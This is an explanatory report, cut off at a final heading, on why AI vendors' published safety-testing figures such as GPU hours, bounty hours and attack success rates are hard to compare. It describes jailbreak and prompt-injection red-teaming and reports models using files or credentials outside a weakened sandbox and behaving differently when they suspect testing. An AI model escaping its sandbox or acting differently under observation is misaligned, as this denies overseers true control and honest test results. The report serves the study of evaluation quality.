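# Comparing Safety-Testing Effort Across AI Vendors and Deployments

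## What is safety-testing effort, and how is it counted?

AI safety testing is the search for unsafe behaviour in an AI system, such as helping with a cyberattack, giving bad medical advice, or deleting files nobody asked it to delete. Companies test their models before release, and governments and independent organisations do some testing of their own. Some testing continues once the public is using the system.

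Safety-testing effort is the people, time, computing power, money and model access that go into this search. Companies publish parts of it, usually as counts such as hours worked or testers hired. A count like this, which leaves out the results and quality of the tests, is a testing volume. Whether it is fair to compare two testing volumes depends first on what they measure.

A vendor is a company that develops an AI model or sells access to it. A deployment is a particular product or service that runs a model, such as a bank's customer-service assistant. Each deployment has its own instructions, tools, users and safeguards. Safeguards are measures that stop a model from giving harmful help, such as training it to refuse or filtering what it writes. One model can run in thousands of deployments, so time spent testing the model does not count as time spent testing the bank's assistant.

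### What testing consists of

In the simplest kind of test, a tester sends the same fixed set of prompts to each model, and a person or a program grades the answers. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues interviewed 22 practitioners who build or use sets of prompts meant to provoke harmful answers, and compared four widely used sets, which range from 500 prompts to about 38,000 human-made comparisons. Some practitioners write prompts from scratch, while others rework older sets or draw on real conversations. Whoever picks the prompts also decides what counts as harm, and most sets are in English only.

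A fixed set of tests is easy to repeat, but it no longer distinguishes between models once most of them score near the top. Models also increasingly detect when they are being tested and may then behave differently, a problem known as evaluation awareness. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, describes both problems.

Red teaming is testing in which people or programs deliberately try to make a system behave unsafely. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the name to a war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red for the enemy. The US National Security Agency brought the idea to computer security in the 1980s. In AI, the red team may consist of staff, hired specialists, crowdworkers or members of the public. People can adapt to the system they are testing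 and follow up on partly successful attempts, which a fixed set of tests can't do. But the results are harder to repeat, since a different team with different instructions may find different things.

In automated red teaming, a person writes instructions for an attacking model, which then writes the attacks. The target model answers, and another model judges whether the answer was unsafe. Often the judge's score goes back to the attacker, which tries again. The usual result is an attack success rate, the share of attempts judged to have produced unsafe behaviour. Most published red teaming is now automated. Of the 228 red-teaming exercises and methods that Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, 190 were automated and 38 relied on people.

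These kinds of test overlap. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), guidance from Singapore's AI safety institute on running evaluations, excludes red teaming from its scope and classifies automated tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests as red teaming. Another organisation could classify the same tests as fixed question sets. A vendor's red-teaming total therefore depends partly on how it classifies its tests.

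Outside government institutes, companies and non-profits use all of these methods. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) found that as of December 2025 most outside evaluators had only ordinary user access. A select few received early or privileged access, usually on terms set in confidential contracts. Brundage and colleagues define an audit as more than a test of the model, because the auditor also checks the company's own safety claims against non-public information.

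Vendors also check their systems after release by monitoring use, paying outsiders who report flaws (a "bug bounty") and collecting incident reports. Testing before release cannot replace these checks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a medical study covering more than 300,000 real interactions, in which models with strong test scores still gave clinically unsafe or ambiguous answers.

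### Two meanings of "benchmark"

AI researchers use "benchmark" to mean a set of test questions with a scoring rule, as does the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in its draft guidance on testing language models. NIST wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, its notice asking for comments on the draft, that consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluations were only beginning to emerge.

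To a manager, benchmarking means measuring one's own firm against others. *Health and safety benchmarking*, a leaflet from Britain's workplace-safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), describes it as comparing an organisation's safety practices and performance with those of its peers and trying to learn from the differences. HSE has also backed a numerical version. In the project reported in HSE's *The development of a health and safety management index*, researchers piloted an index with more than 20 organisations and concluded that it could be used to compare them.

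A number used to compare firms is more clearly called a comparison figure. It gives only a firm's relative position, a weakness that a good test score may not have. HSE (2025) warns users of its figures on work-related stress that a score above the average does not necessarily mean an organisation is doing well. Similarly, the AI vendor with the most testing hours would rank first even if every vendor tested too little.

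Test scores can be used to compare vendors when every vendor's product is given the same test under the same conditions. Hours of red teaming can also be used this way, though they involve no common test.

### From inputs to outcomes

Safety testing is easier to understand as a chain of inputs, activities, outputs and outcomes. Inputs are the staff, time, computing and money that a vendor commits. Activities are the tests that people and programs run with those inputs. The tests lead to outputs, which are the failures that testers find and engineers fix. Outcomes are the harm that does or does not happen when people use the product.

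Take two invented vendors, Northfield and Southmoor, each releasing one product.

| | Northfield | Southmoor |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 4,000 hours from 200 contractors | 600 hours from 12 specialists |
| Activities | 90,000 prompts | 5,000 prompts |
| Outputs | 30 failures found, 10 fixed | 25 failures found, 24 fixed |
| Outcomes in the first month | 100 harmful incidents in 50 million conversations | 10 harmful incidents in 2 million conversations |

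Northfield spent almost seven times as many hours on safety testing as Southmoor. But Southmoor fixed more than twice as many failures, at 25 hours per fix against Northfield's 400. Northfield's product caused fewer incidents per million conversations, 2 against Southmoor's 5. The number of conversations is the exposure, the amount of use over which one counts failures. Without it, Northfield's 100 incidents would look ten times worse than Southmoor's 10. Perhaps Northfield sells a recipe helper that hardly anyone tries to misuse, while Southmoor's product answers chemistry questions, a difference the hours would not show.

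Published effort figures describe the start of this chain. Hours, testers, computing and spending are inputs, and prompt counts are activities. Each later step can fail separately. Testers can work for weeks and find little, either because the model is sound or because they searched badly, and the hour count is the same in both cases. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that finding no risks does not show that the risks are low, particularly when a red team has had limited access or resources. A vendor can also find failures and not fix them. Majumdar and colleagues want organisations to track each finding, rank it by risk, fix it and then check that the fix has not caused a new problem. They argue that red teaming becomes performative without these steps.

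The link from outputs to outcomes is the least understood, and nobody has established how much harm a given number of hours of testing prevents. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, evidence that current risk-management practices work in the real world remains limited, partly because there is little incident reporting and monitoring.

Inputs are still worth knowing, because a vendor that spent no time looking for problems cannot have found any. Inputs are also available on the day of release, before there are any outcomes to measure.

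### The units in use

Effort has no single unit. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a scheme for reporting on AI evaluations, includes fields for computing, number of samples, access, dollars, time and tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). It also asks for the difference between the resources an evaluator planned to use and what happened in practice, and for any caveats about comparing costs between organisations. The units that matter most for comparing vendors are these:

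| Unit | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Person-hours | How long people spent on testing | Their skill, and how much of the time went on actual probing |
| Testers | How many different people tried | How long each one worked, and whether they all tried the same things |
| Prompts or attacks | How many attempts the system faced | How many were near-copies, and how hard they were to withstand |
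| GPU hours (one AI chip running for one hour) | The computing that automated tests used | The speed of the chip, and all human work |
| Calendar days | How long testers had the model | How many people worked on those days |
| Spending | Labour, computing and contracts on one scale | Differences in pay and prices, and what the money bought |
| Depth of access | Which tests were possible | Whether anyone ran them |

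The same unit can cover very different work. In the exercises that Feffer and colleagues reviewed, testers had from 30 minutes to two weeks. Pay ranged from $38 for a brief session to $2,000 for an expert. Some testers needed no particular background, while others needed specialised degrees. Of the 19 exercises with human testers that the researchers sorted by size, 15 had fewer than 100 testers and one had at least 1,000.

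Prompt counts are also ambiguous because one attack may consist of many prompts. One automated method in the review allows up to 20 queries per attack, so a vendor using it could accurately describe the same job as 1,000 attacks or as up to 20,000 queries. Producing a large number of prompts also takes little effort when a machine writes them. In their own experiment, Feffer and colleagues ran 22,500 attacks by generating 100 attack prompts from each of 45 sets of instructions and trying every prompt on five models.

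Depth of access is a grade, unlike the other measures, which are quantities. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides it into three levels. With black-box access, an evaluator sends prompts and reads the answers, sometimes along with the model's written reasoning or with the safety filters switched off. Grey-box access opens part of the system, so the evaluator might see the probability the model gave to each possible next word, or train the model further on chosen examples to bring out hidden abilities. White-box access opens the whole system, including the internal calculations, and allows methods that can uncover dangerous abilities that prompting alone misses. An hour at one level can therefore reveal things that no number of hours at a lower level would. Deeper access also increases the potential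 harm to the vendor if information leaks.

Calendar time also needs care as a measure of effort, because it leaves out how many people worked. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations. Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators with three weeks or less can often find only the obvious weaknesses, because they have no time to design new tests or rerun failed ones. They equate longer access with more expert hours, but they explicitly assume that staffing stays constant. If staffing varies, a longer evaluation can involve less labour. One evaluator working for 20 days puts in 20 person-days, while ten evaluators working for five days put in 50.

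### Who wants to compare, and why

Buyers have the most immediate decision, which is whether to license a product and from which vendor. A hospital or a government office may have nobody on staff who can judge an AI model. Brundage and colleagues argue that a shared independent assessment would spare each buyer from doing its own. Even then, a buyer needs to know about the specific deployment it will use, and it can learn little about that from a vendor's company-wide total of testing hours.

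Insurers must decide whether to cover AI-related harm and at what price. Some exclude it altogether because the risks are new, potentially catastrophic and poorly understood. A rate of incidents per unit of exposure would help insurers most, and testing effort is at best a stand-in until such rates exist. Investors also worry that an accident or a lawsuit will cost them money, and a serious failure at one firm can set back a whole industry, including its safer firms.

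Regulators want to know which companies need a closer look and what to require of all of them. Brundage and colleagues point out that as long as safety practices are hard to compare across organisations, an industry-wide weakness may go unnoticed until something fails.

Vendors themselves would use comparisons to see whether they are falling behind their peers and should hire more testers. Effort figures are directly relevant here because vendors are deciding how much effort to make. Careful vendors also have a commercial reason to want comparisons. Thorough testing is expensive, and a less cautious rival can make similar claims for less money. If customers cannot tell the two apart, the careful vendor bears the cost without reward, a problem economists call adverse selection. Brundage and colleagues expect credible audits to correct this by making real differences visible. A published effort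 figure could do the same only if a careless vendor could not match it cheaply, but a machine can generate another hundred thousand prompts for very little money.

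## What do AI companies disclose about their testing effort?

When a company releases a major AI model, it usually publishes a system card, which describes what the model can do, how the company tested it and what safeguards it has. Most public figures on testing effort come from these cards, and each company decides which figures to include.

OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed figures on their testing effort in 2026. The most detailed figures cover jailbreaks, which are ways past a model's safeguards, especially jailbreaks that would get the model to help with cyberattacks. A universal jailbreak works on many harmful requests, so it worries vendors and testers more than one that works on a single task.

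The table draws on three system cards published in 2026: Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 (June), OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July), and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September). One tester, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), is a government body that tests advanced models. "Blank" means the card's account of that test gives no figure.

| Vendor and model | Who tested | Amount and unit | Access | Duration | What they found |
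|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Fable 5 | Public bug bounty | About 100,000 attempts, estimated at around 1,000 hours | An older model, Opus 4.8, with similar safeguards | Blank | No universal jailbreak; two that worked on one task each |
| Anthropic, Fable 5 | Private bug bounty | 2,000 submissions | Fable 5 | "Brief" | No jailbreak |
| Anthropic, Fable 5 | UK AISI | Blank | Final safeguards | A few hours, then about two days; unfinished at release | A jailbreak for single questions; partial success on longer tasks |
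| Anthropic, Fable 5 | Trajectory Labs | Blank | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About five days on each of two approaches | No universal jailbreak; success on one hard task and several simpler ones |
| Anthropic, Fable 5 | 10a Labs | About 20 hours | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Blank | No jailbreak on the one task tried |
| Anthropic, Fable 5 | Anthropic's automated attacker | Blank | In-house | Blank | 5% of tasks completed |
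| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 | OpenAI's automated search | Over 700,000 GPU hours | In-house | Blank | Universal jailbreaks; the best one no longer worked after fixes |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 | Four private organisations | Blank | Grey-box | More than a month | Number of findings blank; all fixed before launch |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 | UK AISI | "Several rounds" | Grey-box | Blank | Universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse in every round |
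| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's automated search | About 200,000 GPU hours, a partial count | In-house, with the model's reasoning visible | Blank | Further jailbreaks, which OpenAI then worked to block |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Four private organisations | Blank | Grey-box | Blank | No jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria |

No row gives the number of people who took part. OpenAI counts the organisations it hired, and Anthropic counts submissions from bounty hunters. Readers therefore can't work out the person-hours for most of the human testing.

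### OpenAI's 700,000 GPU hours

OpenAI gave its GPU hours in "A100-equivalents", which express time on any chip as time on an A100. The A100 is a data-centre chip that Nvidia introduced in 2020. One A100 would take about 80 years to do 700,000 hours of work, and a thousand would take about a month.

OpenAI spent this computing on an automated search for universal jailbreaks. It then tested the best one on CyberGym, a set of tasks in which a model must reproduce known software flaws. The jailbreak barely weakened the model: with the blocking safeguards off, it solved 83.0% of the tasks under the jailbreak and 83.6% without it. With the safeguards on, the jailbreak succeeded on 10.0% of the tasks, and this rate fell to 0% after OpenAI changed the safeguards.

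That 0% applies to one jailbreak, which OpenAI already knew about when it made the changes. Any assessment of how well the safeguards resist other jailbreaks depends on what other testers found.

Four private organisations had access from 3 June 2026, and OpenAI reports that their testing lasted more than a month. Unlike real attackers, they could see the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations and learned immediately how the filters had classified each attempt. OpenAI says that it fixed everything these testers found before launch, but does not say how many problems they found.

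Some of that month of testing took place after the first customers had the model. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), a small group of trusted partners had access to a limited preview from 26 June, 23 days after the testers began. OpenAI published the full card on 9 July.

UK AISI had similar access and could also read the exact wording of OpenAI's policies. It tested in rounds, and OpenAI improved the safeguards in response to each round's findings. In every round up to the card's publication, UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse, often within hours. Some worked on long tasks that the model carries out by itself, including finding software flaws and developing exploits for them, and seemed to leave the model's abilities intact. OpenAI worked to block the jailbreaks that UK AISI reported, but UK AISI expected more testing to reveal similar ones.

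OpenAI's large automated search missed some universal jailbreaks that skilled testers could find. An outsider without UK AISI's knowledge of the safeguards would probably have needed longer to find one, though the card gives no basis for estimating how much longer.

### Anthropic's 1,000 hours

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 as the public version of a model that it also offers to vetted partners, with fewer safeguards, as Mythos 5. News reports of the launch said that more than 1,000 hours of testing had found no universal jailbreak, but they differed on who had done the testing.

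SecurityWeek and SecurityBrief Asia attributed the more than 1,000 hours of testing on Fable 5 to an external bug bounty. eWeek's *Anthropic Releases Claude ‘Fable 5’ Publicly, Keeps Mythos 5 for Select Partners* attributed them to external red teaming and described the bounty as separate. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* mentions the hours after both internal red teaming and the bounty, so they could belong to either or both.

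The system card attributes the hours to the bounty. Anthropic and Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, ran a public competition that had received approximately 100,000 attempts by 5 June. Anthropic wrote that it believed this corresponded to "on the order of 1,000 hours of effort". The hours are therefore an estimate, equivalent to an average of 36 seconds per attempt. "On the order of" is also looser than "more than", since it could mean several hundred hours or a few thousand.

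Those participants attacked Claude Opus 4.8, an older model, rather than Fable 5. Its safeguards were similar: one filter was the same, while another, which monitors a model's internal activity, had to be trained separately for each model. The attempts on Fable 5 itself came from a private competition with 2,000 submissions, a fiftieth of the public number, and none succeeded.

Anthropic gives several reasons to be cautious about both competitions. Participants had no direct programming access to the model, which ruled out highly automated attacks, and they could not rewind a conversation after the safeguards had blocked it. The private competition was also short and required participants to verify their identities, which limited the number of attempts.

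Besides the bounty, Anthropic built an automated attacker from an earlier Claude model and ran it on a set of short cyber tasks. The attacker got Opus 4.7 to complete 73% of the tasks and Opus 4.8 to complete 57%, each with its usual safeguards, but got Fable 5 to complete only 5%. This is good evidence that Fable 5's safeguards were stronger than its predecessors', because the attacker and the tasks were the same each time. Anthropic did not report how much compute the attacker used.

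Outside companies had mixed results. Trajectory Labs found a way to get the model to complete one of the harder tasks, and took five days to adapt that method to the safeguards as launched. It spent about five more days looking for a universal jailbreak but did not find one. 10a Labs spent about 20 hours on a single task and failed. A third company, ALICE, found that the safeguards blocked borderline requests inconsistently, but it could not get the model to complete any of its assigned tasks.

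UK AISI tested the final version of the safeguards. Within a few hours, its team found a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about offensive cyber work. After about two more days, the team could sometimes get the model to take several harmful steps in a row, but could not reliably get it to complete a long task. UK AISI was still testing when Anthropic released the model.

### Comparing the two figures

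According to the best-known numbers, OpenAI searched for 700,000 hours and testers found universal jailbreaks, while nobody found any in 1,000 hours of testing on Anthropic's Fable 5. These numbers alone could mislead a buyer, because the cards don't show that Fable 5 was the safer product or that Anthropic had hardly looked for jailbreaks.

OpenAI's 700,000 hours are chip time used by its automated search, and Anthropic's estimated 1,000 hours are time spent by its bounty hunters. There is no accepted way to convert one into the other. Both companies used automated and human testing, but OpenAI published no hours for its human testers, and Anthropic published no computing figure for its automated attacker.

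The two results also come from different testers. Anthropic's "no universal jailbreak" result comes mainly from members of the public who tested a substitute model through a restricted interface. Government specialists with inside information about the safeguards found the universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 that alarmed readers. If OpenAI had reported only a public bounty, or Anthropic had given UK AISI several more weeks before publishing, the two cards might have looked much more alike.

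UK AISI tested both GPT-5.6 and Fable 5, but under different conditions. It had several rounds with GPT-5.6 and only a compressed period with Fable 5, for which it also had to adapt its methods to a new kind of long task. It got further with GPT-5.6, finding universal jailbreaks that worked on long tasks. In its statement for Anthropic's card, UK AISI warned that the time and effort it spent on Fable 5 did not measure how robust the model's safeguards were, and that readers could not compare that time and effort directly with its tests of other models.

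Given detailed feedback, skilled testers could repeatedly get past GPT-5.6's cyber safeguards. Skilled testers got past Fable 5's safeguards for single questions within hours, but two more days were not enough to make long tasks work reliably. This is roughly what Anthropic had predicted. It expected the safeguards to hold for "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts" but did not expect them to be perfect.

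### What happened after Fable 5's release

Within days of the launch, a researcher known as Pliny claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5. Anthropic examined the examples and disputed the claim, though it was judging its own product. Kovacs reported for SecurityWeek that the company found Fable 5 had not produced some of the outputs, and that the rest contained general information that was already public. Anthropic's wider review of recent use found no evidence that anyone had bypassed the safeguards to generate truly dangerous content.

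A second report led the US government to order Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for foreign nationals, and Anthropic then withdrew both models from everyone. According to VPNCentral's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass*, Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a possible jailbreak, which was narrow and not universal. The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible*, citing the news site Axios, traced the tip to Amazon and other technology companies. More than 100 security experts and executives signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions, arguing that other available models could also find software flaws.

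Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new filter. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reported that the filter blocked the technique that prompted the government's order in over 99% of cases.

Anthropic's original statement still held, because nobody had publicly shown a universal jailbreak, but it covered less than many readers had assumed. A jailbreak that Anthropic considered narrow was enough to take the product off the market for weeks, and the system card had already reported other narrow ones. When Anthropic (2026) announced the product's return, it argued that the industry needs a consistent way to judge how severe a jailbreak is. Anthropic's *Newsroom* names Amazon, Microsoft and Google among its partners in proposing one.

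### Numbers that do not count safety testers

System cards also contain large numbers that readers could mistake for measures of testing effort. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) reports that the company collected feedback on real use cases from "nearly 200 early-access partners" before release. The same sentence mentions targeted red teaming for cybersecurity and biology as a separate activity.

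An early-access partner is typically a customer who tries a model on its own work, such as writing code or analysing documents. Some partners may well run into unsafe behaviour and report it, but OpenAI does not say whether it asked them to look for such behaviour, how long they spent, or whether they were skilled at attacking models. A vendor could double its number of partners without doing any more safety testing.

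The GPT-6 Astra card similarly reports that OpenAI held a two-day workshop with 25 leading scientists and biosecurity specialists, who helped it work out which biological threats to prepare for and which evaluations to use. Their advice could improve later tests, but the workshop involved no testing.

Some other figures describe a different kind of safety test. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra mentions a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, which OpenAI used to see how often the model misbehaved during ordinary work. Nobody in the simulation was trying to break the safeguards, so adding its tasks to a count of jailbreak attempts would produce a meaningless total.

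### From one release to the next

A single vendor's figures can also be hard to compare over time, because they don't always measure the same thing. OpenAI reported over 700,000 GPU hours of automated red teaming for GPT-5.6 in July and about 200,000 for GPT-6 Astra in September. The September figure covers only one measured part of the work, and within that part it counts only the computing used by the model under attack, not by the attacking models. OpenAI also said that its newer attackers achieve more with the same computing. The two figures therefore don't show whether testing effort fell or rose.

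OpenAI also gave the figure less prominence this time. In July, it listed the 700,000 hours among the six most important things to know about GPT-5.6. The 200,000 hours appear only deep in the GPT-6 Astra card, and the safety overview describes the jailbreak testing without giving any amounts.

The criteria for a universal jailbreak also changed. For GPT-5.6, the first check was whether a possible universal jailbreak produced forbidden output on several examples. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI first assessed how much forbidden behaviour a jailbreak unlocked and then whether the model stayed capable while jailbroken. The four private organisations found no jailbreak that met these newer criteria. GPT-6 Astra may well have been harder to break, as OpenAI's other tests suggest, but some jailbreaks that would have counted in July might not have counted in September.

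Testing time has the longest public record of any measure of effort. In March 2023, OpenAI reported that it had spent six months making GPT-4 safer and that more than 50 outside experts had tested the model. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days for evaluations that had once taken months. OpenAI replied that it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation.

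Private testers had GPT-5.6 for a month or more, which is longer than the days in the Financial Times report and much shorter than GPT-4's six months. These periods do not form a single trend, because GPT-4's six months included improving the model, whereas the figure for GPT-5.6 covers only outside testing of its safeguards.

The list of testers can also change between releases. In September 2026, ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* cited a Financial Times report that Anthropic had not given UK AISI the model before release, although similar US organisations had received it. It was the first time Anthropic had excluded the institute. UK AISI did test GPT-6 Astra before its release that month.

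By November, UK AISI was again testing before release. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) lists it as a pre-release tester of the model behind Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, alongside Frontier Design and METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do. Such a list reveals little about how much testing each organization did. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (thezvi), Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews system cards in his newsletter, inferred from METR's account that METR does not get to run many tests.

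Help Net Security reports that Anthropic ran Mythos 5.2 through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed-off environment meant to keep a model away from other systems. Most of the tasks were impossible without leaving it. Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside in 3.1% of scenarios, a large improvement on 39% for Mythos 5. The scenario count is not comparable with the earlier figures that began with Fable 5's bounty hours, because these scenarios test what the model does unprompted rather than how well its safeguards resist an attacker. Mythos 5.2 also said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested, which makes its good behaviour in the sandbox harder to interpret.

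thezvi describes outside evaluations of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra by UK AISI and the security company Irregular on cyber abilities, and by Sequitur Research and SecureBio on biology. These tests measure how much harm a model could help with if its safeguards failed, so they can't replace the jailbreak testing reported for GPT-5.6. OpenAI reported that resistance to jailbreaks had worsened in some of its own tests, and in response it adjusted what the model refuses.

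## Why can two companies' testing volumes not be compared directly?

Companies may report testing volume in different units. OpenAI reported GPU hours for GPT-5.6, and Anthropic reported bounty hours for Fable 5. Even if two vendors each report 10,000 attempts to make a product behave unsafely, they may not have searched equally hard. One vendor may have attacked an easier target or sent the same few questions repeatedly.

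### Equal counts, different tests

One vendor might test the bare model while the other tests the finished product, with its filters and monitoring. The bare model is usually easier to break. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that OpenAI trained to attack its other models. It specialises in prompt injection, which means hiding hostile instructions in something a model reads, such as an email or a web page. One test left out the safeguards a real product would have, and the paper notes that this made attacks succeed more often than they would for real attackers.

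A product can also fail in ways its model would not, for example by giving the model access to the wrong customer's records. Majumdar and colleagues therefore treat red teaming the model and red teaming the whole system as separate jobs, and argue that AI companies concentrate too much on the model.

Equal testing volumes can also involve different levels of access to the target model. Wallace and colleagues had GPT-5.5 write attacks on an older model, GPT-5.1. When GPT-5.5 had to submit a single attack without testing it, it did about as well as human red-teamers. It did much better when it could test drafts on GPT-5.1 first. A vendor that counts only submitted attacks would report the same volume in both cases.

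Testing volumes are also hard to compare when the testers differ in skill, because a team of beginners can send as many prompts as a team of experts. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, analysed a public competition in which 464 people attacked 13 models, and found that a few skilled people had a disproportionate influence on the results. Five attack templates worked on several models with only small changes, and for each of the top four, a single person had written all the successful versions. Without those four people, the competition would still have had 460 participants but might have missed its most important findings.

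The competition also shows that "attempt" can mean different things. Participants held 271,588 chats with the models and submitted 67,634 of their attacks for judging, of which 8,648 succeeded. The success rate is about one in 31 if every chat counts as an attempt, or one in eight if only submissions count. Dziemian and colleagues used chats, but a vendor could honestly report either.

### What counts as a failure

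Two testers can disagree about whether the same answer is a failure. One may count any partial help with a harmful request, while the other counts only complete and usable instructions. Most vendors and researchers leave this decision to an automated judge, and these judges differ widely in what they count as a failure.

*Escaping Alignment* (2026) reports two judges' scores for the same 12 million answers from one small model. One judge counted 4.4% of them as successful attacks and the other 0.3%. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, asked five leading models to check 6,840 answers that a program had already flagged as harmful. Four agreed in 58% to 67% of cases, and the fifth in only 20%.

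*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) tested the accuracy of six common judges against human labels. On a set of borderline answers, more than a third of the "successes" counted by JailbreakBench, a well-known judge, were answers that people had labelled as failed attacks. The best judge, JADES, wrongly counted 3.9% of the failed attacks in that set as successes.

### When testers stop

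Some testers stop after a fixed number of queries, and others stop when further attempts turn up nothing new. Many automated methods stop working on a request as soon as one attack succeeds, so the same procedure can produce a larger testing volume for a safer product. For example, suppose a tester allows up to 12 tries for each of 100 harmful requests. The tester makes 200 attempts on a product that always complies on the second try, and 1,200 on a product that never complies.

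Money can also decide when testing ends. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, stopped an experiment after 12 rounds partly because of the budget, and had already seen interim results pass the threshold of interest. Tava disclosed this and warned that it weakened the statistics. If a vendor publishes only a total, readers cannot tell whether it stopped because it had finished, run out of money, or reached the launch date.

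### Near-copies and inherited work

A large set of tests may include many near-duplicates. AdvBench is a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, and one practitioner told Alvarado Garcia and colleagues that many of them differ only superficially. *Intent Laundering* (Golchin and Wetter, 2026) found that over 45% of the requests were nearly identical to another in the set. Under a looser definition of similarity, only about 11% were unique, compared with nearly 94% in an equally large sample of school maths problems.

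Automated attackers can develop the same problem during training. Tava trained one to break a small model, rewarding it only for success. Over three runs, it wrote 110,592 training attacks and its typical success rate rose from about 4% to 40%, but its attacks on any given request became more than a third less varied. Wallace and colleagues saw a similar narrowing when they trained an attacker against a single model, and they reduced it by training against many models at once. Tava's experiment was small and measured variety on only 26 requests, but it shows that an attacker's success rate can rise while its attacks become less varied.

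Varying attacks and adapting them to the model's responses can matter far more than making more of them. Franco made 46,956 attempts on Fable 5 with fixed templates and confirmed 17 failures. A method that revised its prompts in response to the model's answers produced 393 confirmed failures in 7,826 attempts, a sixth as many. Each of these adaptive attempts could involve several prompts, so the gap per prompt is smaller.

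Vendors may also reuse testing work from earlier models. OpenAI used early versions of GPT-Red in training its models from GPT-5.2 onwards, so by GPT-5.6 it already had a stock of attacks and a trained attacker. A new company would have to build both, so it might report more testing hours for its first model than OpenAI does for its latest and still cover less.

### When success rates are comparable

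*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that comparisons of attack success rates often fail to support the conclusions people draw from them, even though dividing by the number of attempts seems to make rates easier to compare than volumes.

Similarly, survival rates in medicine can't be compared directly when they cover different lengths of time. If 65% of patients survive for two years on a new treatment and 40% survive for three years on the old one, those figures don't show which treatment is better, however many patients took part.

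Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions that together make a comparison of success rates meaningful. Conceptual coherence means that the quantities the two rates are meant to measure are comparable, as survival over the same number of years would be. Measurement validity means that each rate measures its quantity accurately. To check either one, a reader needs to know what counts as success, which harmful goals the testers pursued, and under what conditions they worked.

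One published comparison that has been criticized as incoherent tested two jailbreak methods on the same model, where they scored 89% and 31%. The researchers generated one answer to each harmful request for the method that scored 31%. For the method that scored 89%, they generated 392 answers to each request and used a program to pick the most promising one.

Repetition alone can produce a gap like this, without any difference in the model's safety. If an attack has a 1% chance of working on each independent try, the chance that 100 tries all fail is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%. With 392 tries, that chance rises to about 98%.

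Chouldechova and colleagues tested the effect of repetition on two versions of Llama 2, an older model from Meta. They generated 49 answers to each of 100 harmful requests at each of 49 settings, or about 240,000 answers per model. Most of the settings control how randomly the model chooses words. About 20% of answers were harmful at almost every setting. But the share of requests with at least one harmful answer in 49 rose as the settings became more random.

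An average can hide this difference. One model might always answer the same 20 of the 100 requests and never answer the other 80, so its success rate is 20% after both one try and 49. Another model might answer every request one time in five. Its success rate is also 20% after one try, but after 49 tries it will almost certainly have answered all 100. More random settings moved Llama 2 towards the second pattern, because many requests that had almost never worked now worked occasionally.

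The researchers also sent 160 requests from another study to Llama 2 without any jailbreak, repeating each one 50 times. They got at least one harmful answer to 83% of the requests. The original study had reported 31% for a single try, and 88% for the best of 17 jailbreak methods with about 50 tries. The two teams used different judges, so these figures are only roughly comparable, but repetition may explain much of the success that the original study credited to the jailbreak methods.

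Many of the 160 requests also failed the validity test, because answering them would do no harm. One asked how paid subscriptions to adult websites work. Chouldechova and colleagues found that answering would clearly break OpenAI's rules in only one out of ten cases in the political activities category.

Judges can make a comparison invalid even when the requests are sound. In an example from the same paper, two systems each give unsafe answers half the time, and a judge correctly classifies 80% of each system's answers. Out of 100 answers from each system, the judge flags 46 from the first (38 of the 50 unsafe answers and 8 of the 50 safe ones) and 60 from the second (45 unsafe and 15 safe). The second system appears more dangerous only because the judge misses fewer of its unsafe answers and wrongly flags more of its safe ones.

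*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) reports the conclusion that the conditions for a valid comparison are rarely met, and notes that the amount of evidence lost was not quantified.

### From success rates to effort

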